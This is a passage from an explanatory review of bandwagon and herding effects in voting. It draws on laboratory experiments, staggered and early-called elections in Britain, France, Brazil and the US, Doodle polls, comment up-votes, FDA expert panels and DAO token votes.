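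| Electorate and condition | A's supporters who abstained | B's supporters who abstained | B's supporters who voted for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six to four, secret, no past counts | 30% | 22% | 2% |
| Six to four, secret, past counts shown | 29% | 36% | between 2% and 11% |
| Six to four, public | 7% | 27% | 11% |
| Five to five, secret, no past counts | 15% | 51% | 0% |
| Five to five, secret, past counts shown | 44% | 83% | 10% |
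| Five to five, public | 16% | 25% | 1% |

In the evenly divided electorates, some of B's supporters voted for the favourite when the ballots were secret and they knew the past counts, although neither they nor the group had anything to gain from it. This almost disappeared when everybody could see their votes. In the six-to-four electorates, by contrast, B's supporters voted for A most often in public, where doing so could look generous.

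These results cast doubt on the claim that secret ballots alone stop herding. In this experiment, secrecy reduced the herding that came from fear of other people's disapproval, but voters could still act on their own wish to back a winner, and secrecy may have removed a restraint on that wish. Morton and Ou were surprised that public voting suppressed this second kind of herding. Perhaps B's supporters did not want to desert B in front of four people who stood to lose $15 each, especially when they could not claim to be helping a majority. When ballots were secret and past counts were hidden, no more than 2 per cent of B's supporters voted for A in either electorate.

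Past counts also affected turnout. In the evenly divided electorates with secret ballots, they raised abstention among B's supporters from 51 to 83 per cent, perhaps because their party was likely to lose. Abstention among A's supporters also rose, from 15 to 44 per cent. An experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2013), which Morton and Ou describe, found that opinion polls increased turnout among the expected majority and led to more landslides. Knowing who is ahead can therefore make the favourite's supporters complacent or more eager to vote.

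The bandwagon figures rest on very few people. Each condition had 20 students, and in the evenly divided electorates only ten of them supported B, so 10 per cent of their choices over eight rounds is about eight votes. The increase under public voting in the six-to-four electorates was also only weakly significant compared with secret ballots with known counts. Because public votes also reveal the count, the experiment could not show the effect of public ballots when past results are unknown.

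### When most people are wrong

In the marble experiments, people know that each signal is right more often than not. They have no such assurance about opinions in real life, since most people may be wrong on some questions. In *The dark side of the vote*, Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019) had groups of five choose between two options, one of which was right. Some groups first saw how another group had voted on the same question.

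Seeing the other group's votes helped when only a minority was prone to the mistake. When a majority was prone to it, voting already produced worse decisions than individuals made on their own, and seeing those votes could make the decisions even worse. In both cases, the cascade model implies that if an earlier group of five has split four to one, a voter who believes that people are usually right should follow its majority whatever her own signal.

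Morton and colleagues also told voters how well similar groups had done, without revealing which option those groups had chosen. A voter who learns that most people like her got the answer wrong should doubt her own answer and vote for the other option. But the information did little to correct people's mistakes. Using it this way takes an extra step of reasoning, and people who scored higher on a measure of cognitive ability were only slightly better at it.

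### From small groups to elections

Experiments support the theory's predictions about incentives fairly well. People rarely pay for a vote that cannot matter, and they herd less when they share a group decision. The equilibrium in which equally informed voters ignore a visible tally fits their behaviour much less well. Not everyone follows the herding equilibrium that Ali and Kartik describe, either. In the juries of twelve that needed ten votes to convict, about a third of the jurors with innocent signals voted to acquit despite the guilty votes they had heard.

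These experiments may understate bandwagons in large elections. With three to twelve voters, one vote has a reasonable chance of changing the result, so a student who votes for the likely winner just to enjoy being on the winning side risks losing real money. One vote among millions is very unlikely to change the result, so a voter can do the same with almost no risk.

A student who has supported "party B" for half an hour in a laboratory may abandon it more readily than someone who has voted for the same party all her life and expects to live under its policies. In Morton and Ou's experiment, the difference between winning and losing was $15, and the students knew one another only by number. They did not have to face an employer or a neighbour afterwards, so the experiment could not measure how much lasting relationships would change a public vote.

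The voters in these experiments also could not choose when to vote. They voted either at the same time or in an order the experimenters set, so the results cannot show whether people would hurry to create a lead or wait to see one. The voters also had unusually clear information. A juror who hears a vote in the marble experiments knows exactly how reliable the signal behind it was, which real voters seldom know about one another.

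## What happens in public elections when results are known before voting ends?

In British general elections before 1918, French presidential elections before 2005 and the Brazilian presidential election of 2018, some people cast secret ballots after hearing how others had voted. Researchers have used all three cases to estimate how this information affected late voters. They had to work from vote totals for whole constituencies or polling stations, and different combinations of individual choices can produce the same total.

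Suppose 100 people have yet to vote and are evenly split between two candidates when they hear that one of them is winning. If five of the loser's supporters switch, the leader gets 55 per cent of these votes. If nine of the loser's supporters don't vote, the leader also gets about 55 per cent (50 votes out of 91). Both count as a *bandwagon effect*, a measured rise in support for the leader after voters learn who is ahead. A fall in support is an *underdog effect*. With three or more candidates, some people may also vote *tactically*, leaving a favourite who cannot win for the candidate they prefer among those who can. This can add to the leader's share even if nobody cares about backing a winner.

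### British seats that changed their polling day

Between 1885 and 1910, British constituencies voted on different days over about a fortnight, and most daily newspapers printed each evening's results the next morning. Early and late seats were different kinds of places, so a direct comparison between them would be misleading. The boroughs mostly voted in the first week, and each 100 miles from London delayed the poll by 2.5 days on average.

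*Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* instead compares each seat with itself over eight general elections. A seat's polling day typically moved by about two days from one election to the next, so the paper tests whether the seat swung further towards the national winner when it voted later. Swing is the average of one party's gain and the other's loss, in percentage points. A seat that voted on the first day of one election and the eighth day of the next swung about 1.65 points further to the winner. That changes the gap between two parties by 3.3 points, and 9.6 per cent of the seats had majorities smaller than that.

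The calculation also has to allow for bandwagons in the previous election. In a seat that votes on the eighth day both times, a party that wins both elections gets the same boost in each, so the boosts cancel out of the swing. If the Conservatives instead win the first election and the Liberals the second, the Conservatives lose a boost of 1.65 points and the Liberals gain one, so the seat swings an extra 3.3 points to the Liberals.

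The effect peaked about seven and a half days after the first polls and disappeared about a week later. These dates are approximate because the formula could only fit a curve with a single bend.

The bandwagon faded partly because late seats were farther from London. It was less than half as strong in Scotland and Wales as in England, perhaps because the news reached remote places late or mattered less there. But it still faded after allowing for distance. The study explains the rest with a model in which some voters do not know which party is more competent. They take an early lead as a sign that better-informed people prefer the leading party, and many switch to it. Others then see how many people have switched and realize that most of the electorate must have been as unsure as they were. This makes the early lead weaker evidence than it had seemed, so they draw back.

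The study left out seats where a third party came first or second, which limited tactical voting. Some voters may still have rallied to the leading party to avoid a parliament without a majority. Changes in turnout did not explain why the bandwagon effect faded, but the effect could still have started because the losing side's supporters stayed at home.

The evidence from individual elections is much weaker. Eight of the 14 estimates that describe the bandwagon's path in single elections could easily be due to chance, and the path in December 1910 did not have the usual shape. But the pooled result holds when any one election is left out. Campaigning mostly stopped once voting began, so late voters had few new arguments to react to. The main exception was in 1886, when, just after polling started, the veteran Liberal John Bright accused Gladstone of hiding his conversion to Irish Home Rule.

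A harder problem is that returning officers chose the polling days. If some of them scheduled a seat's vote early or late because of how they expected it to swing, as Ponsonby suspected, the effect of their planning would look like voters reacting to earlier results.

The bandwagon favoured the party that won the election, and there was no sign of one for the party that was gaining seats. This counts somewhat against the idea that voters were learning from the results, because unexpected success should have impressed them most. (A party that gains seats has not necessarily done better than people expected, though.)

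### French territories that already knew the winner

Before 2005, all of France voted for its president on a Sunday. At 8 p.m. in Paris, when the last mainland polls closed, television channels announced estimates that were usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. It was then early afternoon in France's Caribbean territories and morning in French Polynesia, where people still had most of the day to vote. The mainland has about 96 per cent of the population, so overseas residents who voted after the announcement nearly always knew who had won.

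A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in the western territories to the Saturday before the mainland vote. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with eastern ones such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland results came out. The table shows average turnout in the presidential elections before and after the reform.

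| Territories | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern (never knew the result) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |
| Western (knew it in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |

Turnout rose in both groups, but by about 11 points more in the west (ten using rounded figures). This comparison, known as *difference in differences*, assumes that turnout would have changed equally in both groups without the reform.

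That is a strong assumption to make about five western territories and four eastern ones, especially since 2002 was an unusual election. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round, and a candidate from French Guiana, one of the western territories, stood in the first. Without the first round of 2002, the estimate is 9 points, with a slightly wider margin of error. Including the mainland and all the elections from 1981 to 2012 gives estimates from 6 to 18 points, depending on how the calculation treats long-term trends and differences in population.

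Morton and colleagues also ran *placebo tests*, which look for an effect where there should be none. They found no effect when they pretended that the reform had happened in 1994, or that it had applied to the eastern territories. Because the reform moved voting to Saturday, turnout might have risen just because that day was more convenient. To check this, the researchers looked at parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own member and the mainland result does not settle the local contest. If convenience mattered, turnout should have risen in these elections too. It rose 4 points more in the west than in the east, but giving larger territories more weight removed the difference. With a margin of error of about ten points either way, chance could explain the 4-point difference, but the test cannot rule out that Saturday voting helped.

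The western territories had only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate, and in most of these elections they could not have changed the result even if everyone there had voted the same way. The 11 points therefore measure how many people stay at home when the result is already decided. A running tally in a close race could instead raise turnout, because it would show late voters that their votes might matter.

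The evidence that the news also won votes for the leader is much weaker. Morton and colleagues compared candidates' leads on the mainland with their leads in the western territories. Before the reform, each extra point of lead on the mainland was associated with a lead 1.18 points larger in the west. After the reform, it was associated with a lead 4.04 points smaller. They took the change as a sign that western voters had followed the mainland when they could see its result.

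But the later figure comes from only four rounds of voting. Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds in 2007, by 5.3 and 6.1 points, and François Hollande led both in 2012, by 1.5 and 3.3 points. If the western territories preferred Hollande to Sarkozy, they would have favoured the leader more in 2012, when the national lead was smaller, even if herding had not changed. Even if the bandwagon was real, Morton and colleagues could not tell whether people had switched sides or the loser's supporters had stayed at home.

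### Queues at Brazilian polling stations

Brazilian polling stations close at 5 p.m. local time. Officials hold back the presidential count until the stations in the westernmost time zone have closed, which in 2018 was 7 p.m. in Brasília. That year about half the electorate had to identify themselves by fingerprint, and faulty readings caused long queues. Anyone already in the queue at closing time could still vote. In the first round, 8,548 voting machines, about 1.9 per cent of the total, were still in use when the first figures came out. Those figures showed Jair Bolsonaro with 49 per cent and Fernando Haddad with 26.

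Araújo and Gatto, in *Casting ballots when knowing results*, compared these machines with those that closed earlier. They allowed for the length of the delay, the share of fingerprint failures, turnout, the time zone, and voters' age, sex and schooling. At the late machines, Bolsonaro's share was 5.69 points higher than expected, Haddad's was 7.41 points lower, and third-placed Ciro Gomes's was 1.97 points lower. In the runoff between Bolsonaro and Haddad, only about 1,080 machines closed late enough for their last voters to have seen results. Bolsonaro's share at those machines was 11.76 points higher.

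The Brazilian rules help separate the possible explanations. In a two-candidate runoff, voters have no reason to vote tactically. Nobody could join the queue after closing time, so the news could not bring out more Bolsonaro supporters, although it could have led some Haddad supporters to leave. Discouraged voters could also have cast blank or spoiled votes, but the share of each changed by less than one percentage point. Araújo and Gatto concluded that voters had switched to the leader.

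To check whether the queues themselves had turned people towards Bolsonaro, who ran as an outsider, they also ran a placebo test on stations that closed late but before any results were out. Bolsonaro did 2.84 points worse there in the first round and 1.14 points worse in the runoff, so waiting alone does not seem to have won him votes.

But delayed stations also differed from the others in ways that make the estimates hard to trust. Nearly 90 per cent of voters in the poorer North and Northeast had registered their fingerprints, compared with 36 per cent in the wealthy Southeast. Even after allowing for age, sex and schooling, the stations where people voted late in 2018 had given Haddad's party 4.8 points more in 2014 than other stations, and its main rival 8 points less. Araújo and Gatto found this reassuring because it shows that these places did not already lean to the right. But the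 differences are about as large as the effect they were trying to measure. Classrooms in the same school often had separate machines, so comparing late and punctual classrooms would have avoided much of the problem.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that Bolsonaro's share fell in a straight line as the delay grew, by 0.065 points per minute in the first round, or 7.8 points over two hours. Late stations were 5.69 points above this line, so a station that closed two hours late still gave Bolsonaro about 2 points less than a similar one that closed on time. If the decline actually levelled off after the first hour, late stations would be above the line even if nobody in the queue had seen a result.

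The size of the runoff effect is another reason for doubt. A machine's total includes all the votes cast on it since the morning. If a quarter of them came after the results appeared, an overall rise of 11.76 points would mean Bolsonaro's share among late voters rose by 47 points. If only a tenth came that late, it would have to rise by 118 points, which is impossible.

Finally, the runoff result depends heavily on the small western state of Acre. Polls there closed at exactly the time when the national figures came out, so a station that ran one minute late counted as having seen the results. Araújo and Gatto repeated their analysis without Acre, and in several other ways:

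| Stations compared | Bolsonaro's gain, first round | Bolsonaro's gain, runoff |
|---|---|---|
| All, main estimate | 5.69 | 11.76 |
| All, without allowing for turnout or voters' age, sex and schooling | 8.94 | 7.52 |
| Only those with at least one fingerprint failure | 4.55 | 8.40 |
| All except those in Acre | 6.38 | 49.89 |

The paper describes the results without Acre as consistent with the main ones, but they imply a gain of 50 points, which is not believable. The same calculation has the share of spoiled votes falling by 17.8 points, when only 7.3 per cent of votes were spoiled in the average station. The cause is probably the model's assumption of a straight-line trend. The average delay in the runoff was under two minutes, so the model extrapolates from very short delays to ones of more than two hours. For delays that long, it predicts that Bolsonaro would have lost 27 points, so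 any station that did not follow the prediction appears to show a huge bandwagon effect.

The first-round estimates are more consistent, and all of them suggest a bandwagon effect. They are reasonable evidence that some late voters moved to Bolsonaro, but they don't establish how many.

### Exit polls and early calls

French law forbids anyone to publish exit polls before the last mainland polls close, but it does not bind foreign media. During the second round of the 2017 presidential election, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF published figures it attributed to four unnamed pollsters (Fortune, 2017). Before the first round, France's polling watchdog had said that the country's nine main pollsters had agreed not to conduct exit polls, and that any early figures could only be rumours (Reuters, 2017).

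The 2022 version of *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections* estimated that turnout fell 3 to 4 percentage points after the Belgian figures appeared, but noted that earlier elections had shown similar patterns. The published version (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) added the 2022 election as a comparison, and the estimate fell to 1.1 points. Most of the original estimate may therefore have been unrelated to the leak.

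The fall was larger near the Belgian border, which supports the idea that the leak caused it. One would expect a small effect, since opinion polls had already predicted that Emmanuel Macron would beat Marine Le Pen. Grillo and Raiber found some signs that the leak helped the loser, reducing the winning margin by up to one point.

An exit poll may also increase turnout. In June 2009, Danes voted on whether a first-born daughter should inherit the throne ahead of her brothers. Nearly everyone who intended to vote was in favour, but the change also needed yes votes from 40 per cent of the electorate. On the afternoon of the vote, a television channel published an exit poll predicting that yes votes would reach only 37.9 per cent. Turnout then rose sharply, and the final figure was 45.1 per cent. Newspapers credited the exit poll with saving the reform.

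Andersen and Jensen (2010), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, explain why this conclusion may be wrong. People who know an exit poll is coming may wait for it before deciding whether to vote. Suppose that without a poll, 60 supporters would have voted in the morning and 40 in the evening. If 20 of the morning voters wait to see the poll, it will show too few yes votes, and 60 supporters will vote in the evening. The poll will seem to have produced a surge, although the same 100 people have voted. Measuring the poll's effect requires knowing how people would have voted without one, and turnout before its release does not show that. In the model, supporters may also do the opposite and vote early to show others that the target is within reach.

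Americans have argued longest about early results in the 1980 presidential election. NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner shortly after 8 p.m. Eastern time, more than two hours before polls closed in the West. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (1)*, Jimmy Carter then conceded with an hour of voting left on the West Coast. Democrats were furious because people who went home without voting also missed the other contests on the ballot. Al Ullman, who lost his Oregon seat in Congress, was among those who partly blamed the early projections.

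Estimates of how an early call affects turnout range from no effect to a fall of 6 to 12 per cent, according to *Scooping the Voters?* (Delli Carpini, 1984). They differ mainly because researchers made different comparisons. Epstein and Strom, who found no effect, compared five western states with 35 others. But polls were still open in some of those 35 states, so the early call could have reduced turnout in both groups.

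The high estimate comes from John Jackson, who added telephone interviews to a national election survey. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did TV change Election '80?* reported that he had data from about 1,800 people, and that the projections or the concession had probably kept millions from voting. The method relies on people correctly remembering whether they voted and when they heard the news, and Morton and colleagues note that critics have called such surveys unreliable.

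Delli Carpini used the actual closing times in all 435 congressional districts and compared each district's vote with its own average since 1968. Turnout fell slightly more where polls had still been open. The Democratic vote fell somewhat more than turnout did, so the news may have hurt Democrats more. In as many as 14 congressional races, the winner's margin was smaller than the estimated effect. The early call may not have decided all 14, because an estimate for the average district may be wrong for any particular one. Delli Carpini also could not separate the effect of NBC's announcement from that of Carter's concession, which many voters may have taken more seriously.

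### Learning about candidates or uniting behind one

In American presidential primaries, voters in late states know the early results. Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily opinion polls from the 2004 Democratic contest to see how results in some states affected voters elsewhere. In their model, voters learn about a candidate's quality only from results they did not expect. John Kerry unexpectedly won early states and then took votes from Howard Dean. Knight and Schiff estimated that early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late voters.

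That figure assumes that polls change because voters are learning, but early winners also attract money and news coverage, and their rivals may drop out. Like-minded voters may also want to unite behind one candidate rather than split their votes. *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System*, which covers the primaries from 2000 to 2012, treats such coordination as a separate benefit of voting in turn. The danger is that late voters unite behind a poor candidate because he happened to do well early. Hummel and Knight (2012), in *Sequential or Simultaneous Elections?*, likewise conclude that staggered elections give too much weight to what the early states know and want.

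California's 2008 primary offers a cleaner comparison. Some precincts were so small that the state made everyone in them vote by post, often before the latest news, while voters elsewhere could choose whether to. Morton and colleagues describe a study by Meredith and Malhotra, who found that candidates who had already withdrawn got significantly more votes in the postal precincts. Barack Obama got fewer votes there. Later voters clearly benefited from having more information, because they could avoid wasting their votes on someone who had left the race. Obama's higher share among them could reflect a bandwagon, other late news, or supporters of the withdrawn candidates moving to him.

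Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud studied the effect of being ahead using 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections with two rounds. They focused on those where the top two candidates had nearly tied in the first round. Which of them came first was close to a matter of luck, so the lead was almost no evidence of quality. *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* (Gill, 2020) reports that the candidate who had come first was 5.8 percentage points more likely to win the seat.

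Part of this advantage arose because some second-place candidates withdrew, but first-place candidates usually also did better when both stayed in. Pons and Tricaud attribute this to people who like to be on the winning side. The advantage was largest when the top two had similar politics, which suggests that some voters used the ranking to decide which of two acceptable candidates to unite behind. Neither motive requires voters to think that a lead of a few votes is evidence of who would do the job better.

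An early lead can also make people like a candidate more. In experiments described by Ruhr University Bochum, participants saw a vote count in which one candidate led at first and then lost. They still viewed the early leader more favourably, and when the researchers reversed the order of the interim results, the preference reversed too. The participants were judging a count after voting had closed, so the experiments do not show that interim results change how people vote.

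### Banning the news or moving the vote

Many countries, including Britain, ban the publication of exit polls while voting is under way. Morton and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 66 countries. Of the 59 that allowed exit polls, 41 banned publishing them before voting ended. Such bans have become harder to enforce. In 2009, exit polls from German regional elections appeared on Twitter before voting ended, despite a possible fine of €50,000.

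Canada tried a much broader ban, making it an offence from 1938 to transmit actual results from one constituency to another where people were still voting. Polls in Newfoundland once closed four hours before those in Vancouver, so without the ban some western voters could have heard a good part of the national result before they voted. In 1996 the government also changed polling hours so that voting would end at about the same time in most of the country. After that, fewer than a tenth of constituencies could release results while people in the west were still voting.

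In the 2000 election, Paul Bryan of British Columbia deliberately broke the law by posting results from Atlantic Canada on his website. A court fined him $1,000, and he argued that the ban violated his freedom of expression. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban 5–4 in 2007, reasoning that all voters should have equal information. By the 2011 election, large numbers of people were on social media, and many openly mocked the ban. The election authority stopped looking for violations, the government called the law unenforceable, and Parliament repealed it in 2014. The change in polling hours remained, so late voters could still learn little before their polls closed.

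The United States has no legal ban on early projections. After 1980, members of Congress proposed bills to stop broadcasters from announcing results or projections while people were still voting, but the bills raised free speech objections and none became law. Some news organizations have since agreed to hold back certain results until polls close on the West Coast. California's secretary of state, March Fong Eu, suggested opening western polls at 5 p.m. on the day before the election and closing them 24 hours later, so that most people there would have voted before any projection.

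France's move to Saturday voting in its western territories worked in much the same way. People there now vote before news of the mainland results arrives, so nobody has to block it. The change could not help mainland voters, who can still read early estimates on Belgian and Swiss websites on the afternoon of the election.

A common polling day can also reduce fraud. American states once voted for president on different days, and Congress gradually moved national elections to a single day in November between the 1840s and the early 1900s. ICPSR's *Natural experiment reveals how election timing prevents voter fraud* describes research by Ferlenga and Knight (2025), who used this gradual change to study the effect on fraud. Staggered polls could give people time to vote in more than one place, as in Britain before 1918, and a ban on publishing results would not have prevented that.

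## What happens in online polls, expert panels and token-holder votes?

Polling stations publish only totals, but online polls, expert panels and blockchain votes often record what each person chose and when, so researchers can check whether people agreed with those who voted before them. Such agreement doesn't prove that earlier votes influenced later ones, because people with similar schedules, evidence or interests will often agree anyway. Also, when everyone can see who chose what, a voter may be reacting to the count or to the fact that others will see her choice.

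### Finding a time to meet

On the scheduling website Doodle, an organizer proposes several meeting times and each participant ticks the ones she can manage. Participants can see the names and answers of everyone who has already replied if the poll is open, but never if it is hidden. Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created by American users in the summer of 2011. On average, people accepted 53 per cent of the proposed times in open polls and 39 per cent in hidden ones. Their answers also matched earlier answers more closely in open polls.

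People can give the same answer without influencing each other. Suppose 80 per cent of people are free at noon on Tuesday and 20 per cent at six on Friday evening. Two people who never see each other's answers will still agree about any given slot 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50 per cent if each slot suited half of people. Even in hidden polls, participants' answers had a small positive correlation with earlier ones, probably because some times suit almost everybody.

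Comparing open polls with hidden ones accounts for these shared constraints only if the two kinds of poll are about similar events. Zou and colleagues state this assumption, and they found the same patterns when they compared polls of the same size. But organizers choose whether to hide the answers, and they may do so more often when the participants are strangers or clients, who may be less flexible than friends.

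The first people to reply give some reason to doubt the assumption. They were usually the organizers and had no earlier answers to follow, yet they accepted roughly 64 per cent of the proposed times in open polls and 44 per cent in hidden ones. These figures are estimates based on how far they exceeded the average. Much of the overall gap therefore cannot come from following earlier answers. Either the events were different, or people accept more times when they know that others will see their names.

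The pattern of extra ticks in open polls is better evidence of influence. Zou and colleagues looked at the eleventh person to reply in larger polls. In open polls, this person was more likely than in hidden polls to accept times that nearly all or hardly any of the first ten had accepted. There was no clear difference for times that four or five had accepted. If people in open polls just had more free time, we would expect them to accept more of those times too.

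The same people accepted both the popular and the unpopular times. The table covers people who ticked a time that all ten earlier people had accepted and shows how often they also ticked other times.

| Earlier people who had accepted the other time | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| None of ten | 8% | 5% |
| One of ten | 20% | 9% |
| Four of ten | 44% | 55% |
| Five of ten | 51% | 66% |
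| Eight of ten | 70% | 69% |
| Nine of ten | 76% | 76% |

People ticked more of the times that had little chance of winning in open polls than in closed ones. If they had been trying to save effort, they would have ticked fewer, because they would not have bothered to check their diaries for those times. Zou and colleagues suggest that people want to look cooperative. Ticking an inconvenient time makes someone look flexible, and it is safe if almost nobody else can come then. Ticking a moderately popular time is riskier, because one more tick might help it win.

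If this is right, people tick extra times because others will see their names, and they use the running tally to choose times that are unlikely to win. This can mislead the organizer, and if several people do it, the group may end up with a time that suits few of them.

Zou and colleagues also simulated voters who accept all their favourite times, but accept less convenient ones only if they are very popular or very unpopular. The simulation reproduced the pattern in the real polls. This is weak support for the explanation, because the simulated voters were programmed to behave that way.

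*The Influence of Early Respondents* (Romero, Reinecke and Robert, 2017), a larger study, used more than 1.3 million Doodle polls. Yaish and colleagues report that it found early participants influenced the result more than late ones. Herding would produce this, but an organizer who replies first may also have proposed times she already knew would suit the group. *Doodle around the world*, by Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues, found strong correlations between national culture and how people answered polls in 211 countries. According to Zou and colleagues, participants in more collectivist countries tended to coordinate more in open polls, so their own study used only American polls.

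### One artificial vote

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by creating the early votes themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, did this on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Because they chose the comments at random, those with an artificial up-vote were no better on average than the others.

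An artificial up-vote made readers 32 per cent more likely to vote a comment up. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted it up, about 66 would do so after the artificial vote. The effect accumulated and raised these comments' final scores by 25 per cent on average. An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it with up-votes.

Muchnik and colleagues concluded that the artificial votes raised scores both by changing readers' opinions and by leading more readers to vote. Higher turnout raised scores because readers of this site tended to vote up. Suppose 40 readers would have voted a comment up and 10 down, for a score of 30. If a fifth more people vote and opinions stay the same, there are 48 votes up and 12 down, and the score rises to 36. The effect of the artificial votes also varied with the topic and with whether the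 reader regarded the commenter as a friend or an enemy.

This is the clearest evidence that a visible score can change later votes, since shared tastes and the quality of the comments cannot explain it. But rating a comment takes one click and has almost no consequences. A reader can also vote up as many comments as she likes, so she doesn't have to choose between them. People may be harder to sway when they have to choose between options that matter to them.

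### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult drug applications. Until 2007, members usually voted aloud in seating order and explained their votes as they went. When a panel considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

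In August 2007 the FDA told its advisory panels to vote simultaneously. Members now press buttons to vote, then say how they voted and why. This hides the running tally but not the individual ballots. Urfalino and Costa, in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe the new procedure as still open, but simultaneous.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change.

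| | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous decisions | 48% | 29% |
| Average share of votes on the majority side | 87% | 84% |
| Votes in favour of the drug | 66% | 61% |

Newham and Midjord found that a member voting in turn was 6 percentage points more likely to agree with the person before her, after allowing for differences between drugs and between members. But members may also agree because the evidence is clear. To estimate how many votes were due to herding, Newham and Midjord built a *structural model*, a set of equations for how members decide, and chose the values that best fitted the votes.

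In the model, the right answer to each question is yes or no. Each member has a private signal s between 0 and 1, with density 1 + τ(2s − 1) if the answer is yes and 1 − τ(2s − 1) if it is no, so higher signals are evidence for yes. A larger τ means better evidence. A member votes yes if she thinks the probability that yes is right is above π, so a cautious member has a high π. Each member is a "herd type" with probability λ. Herd types take earlier votes into account as well as their own signals, while other members use only their own signals.

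Newham and Midjord estimated τ at 1.26, which means a signal points the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. They put π at 0.58 and λ at 0.48, so about half the members took earlier votes into account.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right at first, and that members vote for whichever seems more likely. The first member, whose vote is right 80 per cent of the time, votes yes, which makes the odds on yes 4 to 1. If the second member is a herd type, she will vote no only if her own evidence favours no by more than 4 to 1. If her evidence against the drug is weaker than that, she will vote yes, although she would have voted no on her own.

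Most herd types still vote as they would have alone, because their own evidence agrees with the earlier votes or is strong enough to outweigh them. In simulations with the estimated values, about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn, or about one vote in a panel of eleven, were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the earlier votes.

One vote seldom changes which side has the majority, but it can turn a ten-to-one split into a unanimous recommendation. The FDA has followed 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 81.8 per cent of majority ones. Clearer evidence in the unanimous cases probably explains part of that difference.

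Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones. The model classed 55 per cent of them as herd types, compared with 38 per cent of regular members. Patient representatives had the lowest estimate, at 32 per cent, though it is imprecise.

### Votes or discussion?

The simultaneous votes provide the model's estimate of how often members agree when they cannot see one another's choices. This works only if members had similar evidence before and after 2007. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou argue in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the new procedure also changed the discussion before the vote, which the model leaves out.

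Chan and Markou studied 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent after the change. Allowing for differences in the products, questions and panels reduces the fall to about 12 percentage points, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent. To measure the range of each discussion, they had a computer place words with similar meanings close together in a 100-dimensional space, then calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. By this measure, discussions became broader after 2007. Members also addressed more of their questions to one another, and their speaking times became more equal.

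Chan's explanation, in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, is that people who expect to hear everyone's vote and reasons have less incentive to ask questions beforehand. Those who must vote without that help try to learn more during the discussion, which broadens it and brings out more reasons to disagree. Chan and Markou attribute 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity to this change. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, also found that deliberation made FDA panels significantly more accurate.

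After Chan and Markou allowed for the broader discussions, the remaining effect of the new procedure was no longer statistically significant. However, its margin of error included both zero and the whole of the original effect. Herding may therefore explain less of the fall than it seemed to, but the result doesn't rule out that members followed one another. In Newham and Midjord's data, voting in turn increased agreement with the previous vote by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each seat further along the voting order. This trend is only weakly significant, but it is consistent with herding, since later members had more votes to follow, whereas a narrow discussion should affect everyone alike.

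Every panel changed its procedure at the same time, so there is no unchanged group to compare them with. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest during these years, which could have affected both the discussions and the votes. Chan and Markou allowed for the conflicts that members declared, and found similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change.

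Their figures on what later happened to the drugs suggest that the panels' advice improved:

| Drugs that the panel recommended and the FDA approved | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn because of safety or poor results | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, but given one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label. Problems with more recently approved drugs have had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained clear, but the fall in withdrawals could have been due to chance. The figures also cannot show how many good drugs the panels rejected. But approval rates did not fall after 2007, so the panels do not seem to have avoided mistakes just by recommending fewer drugs.

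Simultaneous voting also does better in Newham and Midjord's model, especially when members' evidence is weak or when they forget that earlier voters may have been following others. The case for hiding the tally in these panels therefore holds under either explanation. Hiding it makes votes more independent, which helps if herding was the main problem, and gives members a reason to question one another before they vote, which helps if the main problem was poor discussion.

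### When a few token holders decide

When a DAO records its votes on a blockchain, anyone can look up how an account voted, when, and with how many tokens, as Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) point out in *Perils of current DAO governance*. Such records often show people voting alike, but herding is only one of several possible reasons.

The simplest explanation for agreement among token holders is that nearly everyone supports most proposals. In *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, Messias and Pahari (2023) studied the DAO that governs Compound, a lending service, and found that on average 89 per cent of the votes on its proposals were in favour. If each voter independently had an 89 per cent chance of voting yes, any two would agree about 80 per cent of the time without either copying the other.

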